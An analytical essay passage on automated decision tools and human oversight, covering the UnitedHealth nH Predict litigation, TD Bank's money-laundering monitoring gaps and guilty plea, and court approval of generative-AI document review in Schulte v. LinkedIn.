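The software in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict, comes from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a fractured leg and ankle, received about 19 days of rehabilitation before UnitedHealth stopped paying. His family paid for nearly a year more, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, which was filed in November 2023.

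The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict decide when coverage ended, although its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. But its staff may have had little freedom to depart from the prediction. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, by an industry critic, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, staff could still make exceptions, but they would have to offset each longer stay with a shorter one.

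The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. News reports and social media posts often give that 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only the denials that patients appealed. If UnitedHealth had issued 100,000 denials, about 200 patients would have appealed and 180 would have won. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high.

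Figures for all private Medicare plans are more informative because more people appealed. In 2023 the plans denied 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so the plans reversed roughly one denial in ten. Some of the reversals may have been due to new paperwork rather than a mistake in the original decision.

In February 2025 the court let the plaintiffs' contract claims proceed but held that federal law blocked several of their state-law claims. In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who used it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board,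 but it does not require the company to hand over the source code or the underlying data. This seems sensible, because the dispute is about how much staff relied on the prediction, and instructions and bonuses are better evidence of that than code.

The judge noted a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't show how many denials were wrong or whether the tool caused them, since other policies may have changed at the same time.

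The plaintiffs also argue that members paid too much for their insurance because they didn't get the review they had been promised. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) calls the overpayment a "price premium". On that theory, even a member who was never wrongly denied could have lost money, because human review was part of what she bought. UnitedHealth wants to raise a defence based on the rates it files with the government, but the plaintiffs say it is too late to add one.

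As of October 2026, no court had yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other members or whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions. The families in the named cases had paid around $220,000 for care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

### The payments that TD Bank never monitored

The facts about TD Bank are much firmer, because the bank accepted the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* when it pleaded guilty in October 2024. Its software used about 40 rules to flag suspicious transactions, but the bank had excluded most transactions from it, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, a network that carries payments such as wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software left 92% of transactions unexamined. These were worth about $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the value of all transactions.

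With that much excluded, better analysts could have done little. The formula for overall recall needs another term:

overall recall = share of suspicious activity examined × filter's recall × analysts' recall

Suppose suspicious activity was spread evenly by value, so the software examined 26% of it, and the filter and the analysts each had 90% recall.

| | Share examined | Filter's recall | Analysts' recall | Overall recall |
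|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 26% | 90% | 90% | 21% |
| Perfect analysts | 26% | 90% | 100% | 23% |
| Software examines twice as much | 52% | 90% | 90% | 42% |

The 90% figures are invented, and suspicious activity was probably not spread evenly. Many of the excluded payments were low-risk, so the real loss may have been smaller. But no improvement in the filter or the analysts could have raised overall recall above the share examined.

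Some rules were almost useless even for payments that the software examined. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two rules designed for larger wire transfers. The rules triggered an alert only for more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. But the bank limited customers to $10,000 of Zelle activity in any 30 days, so suspicious Zelle payments would hardly ever trigger an alert. A year later, the bank's executives told their regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

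In about 2011 the bank had also switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, planning to adjust them and turn them back on, but it left them off until late 2022. In the meantime, one money-laundering group deposited more than $122 million in cash in a single account without triggering an alert, though one of the disabled rules would have produced about 161 alerts.

TD's managers knew what could happen to a bank that stopped testing its thresholds. After another bank, evidently U.S. Bank, settled in February 2018, a senior compliance executive at TD told colleagues that TD tested below the threshold of every rule. But TD had effectively stopped this testing by the start of that year, and it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules over the next five years. Staff repeatedly proposed new rules, but managers rejected or postponed many of them, often because of a policy of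 keeping budgets flat. TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits had risen by about 26%.

Employees noticed some of the activity that the software missed. One launderer, Da Ying Sze, moved more than $470 million through the bank, sometimes depositing over $1 million in cash in a day. When an employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Branch staff reported some of his group's deposits, but the team that received the reports was understaffed. In August 2020 a manager let the team tell branches that they did not need to report the same customers again unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank had decided to accept the activity.

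A senior executive regularly received analyses that listed Sze's network among the bank's most unusual customers. She did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. Even when reviewers decided to close a customer's accounts, the bank took nearly four months on average to do so. Between 2018 and 2021, customers it had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts.

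The Justice Department announced $1.8 billion in penalties and an independent monitor for TD Bank. Penalties from other authorities brought the total to about $3 billion, according to Courthouse News. Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties* reports that prosecutors had also charged more than two dozen people, including five bank employees. The five had helped launderers by opening and maintaining accounts, often for bribes, rather than by overlooking alerts as analysts.

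### Courts and software that selects legal documents

In the insurance cases, the plaintiffs object that software replaced human review. Courts have been more willing to allow this in document disputes. In 2012, Andrew Peck became the first US judge to approve software that learns which documents are relevant, in the discrimination lawsuit *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, explains that he approved it for suitable cases with large volumes of documents, provided the lawyers followed a reasonable process and checked its quality.

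*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust lawsuit, extended this approach to generative AI in the summer of 2026. LinkedIn first applied 25 search strings to its employees' files. It then planned to use Relativity's aiR, the tool in the Redgrave study, for the final decision on which remaining documents were relevant. People would check only samples from each category, whereas in most of the other cases a person is at least supposed to approve each flagged item.

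The plaintiffs did not object to aiR itself, but they asked Judge Laurel Beeler to stop LinkedIn from using search strings to discard documents before running aiR, to make it run aiR on all the files, and to make it disclose its error rates, elusion estimates and number of human reviewers. Beeler refused all three requests. The files of 19 employees came to several terabytes, so running aiR on everything would have been expensive, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the search strings were inadequate. She did order the two sides to discuss the strings.

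Beeler gave two reasons for not ordering the error estimates, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. LinkedIn had already disclosed what the agreed rules for the case required, and courts generally do not order one side to explain how it searched unless the other side identifies a specific deficiency. She treated aiR as a form of technology-assisted review, the usual legal term for software like that in *Da Silva Moore*.

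The second reason puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because they see only the documents that LinkedIn hands over, and an elusion estimate is one of the few ways to find out what is missing. But courts don't usually demand error rates from lawyers who read documents themselves, and those lawyers can miss a lot too. *Old Rules, New Tools* (Davies, Wenzel and Guruli, 2026) suggests that the two sides agree on rules for disclosing error figures before the search begins.

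Peck describes *Schulte* as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions about relevance. But Beeler did not have to decide whether the tool was accurate, because nobody challenged it. Her ruling also does not bind other judges. No one has shown that LinkedIn withheld a relevant document by mistake, so nobody has faced any consequences yet.

### What the records preserve

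Cases like these can show how a failure develops inside a firm, which experiments rarely can. TD's internal messages and budgets show that staff saw the gaps and proposed solutions but were overruled over cost. Cigna's monthly scorecards recorded how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs will get documents going back to 2017, so they can compare how staff worked before and after nH Predict was introduced.

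Such records are better at showing how fast people worked than what they thought. A scorecard can suggest that a doctor had no time to read a file, but a doctor who spent five minutes and then copied the software's answer would look diligent. Firms that keep fewer records also leave less evidence. If Cigna had never recorded how long its doctors took, the public might not have learned about the 1.2 seconds.

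Lawsuits can't show how common these failures are. The Cigna documents became public because someone gave them to reporters, and TD did not discover its corrupt employees until police arrested one of them. Patients who pay a wrongful bill without complaint leave no court record, and neither do insurers whose doctors review claims carefully. ProPublica reports that other insurers have used systems similar to PxDx, but that doesn't show how often their denials are wrong. Independent physicians could estimate that error rate by reviewing a random sample of denials, including those no one appealed.

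### Who took the blame

In most of these cases, plaintiffs or prosecutors pursued the firm rather than its employees, which counts against a simple version of Elish's argument. One reason may be scale. In an accident like Three Mile Island, a few operators made visible mistakes within hours. When an insurer's doctors sign 300,000 denials in two months, it is hard to believe that each doctor independently chose to be careless. The insurers had also made the promises in their plans, and a company can pay far more in damages than an employee.

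Lawsuits are poor evidence of whether employees were blamed, though, because a firm can discipline or dismiss a reviewer without any public record. If HEALTH CARE un-covered's account of the 1% target is right, naviHealth's staff also risked punishment for departing from the software rather than for following it, a pressure that Elish's argument does not emphasise.

Elish's argument fits the firms' defences better. Cigna cited its medical directors' control over PxDx as proof that a doctor had decided. UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, which implies that its staff do. In both cases, having a person involved helps protect the system from criticism, even though the firm would pay any damages. Drozd's ruling limits that defence, but only for patients whose plans promise that a doctor will decide.

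The lawyers in a case like *Schulte* could be more exposed. US federal rules require a lawyer to sign each response to a request for documents, certifying that she made a reasonable inquiry, and a court can penalise the lawyer, her client or both if she did not. The document population in *Schulte* was 204,444, and a lawyer who relied on aiR might have read only a sample. If an important email later turned out to be missing, she would have to defend the choice of tool, the search strings and the checks, even if a colleague had chosen all three.
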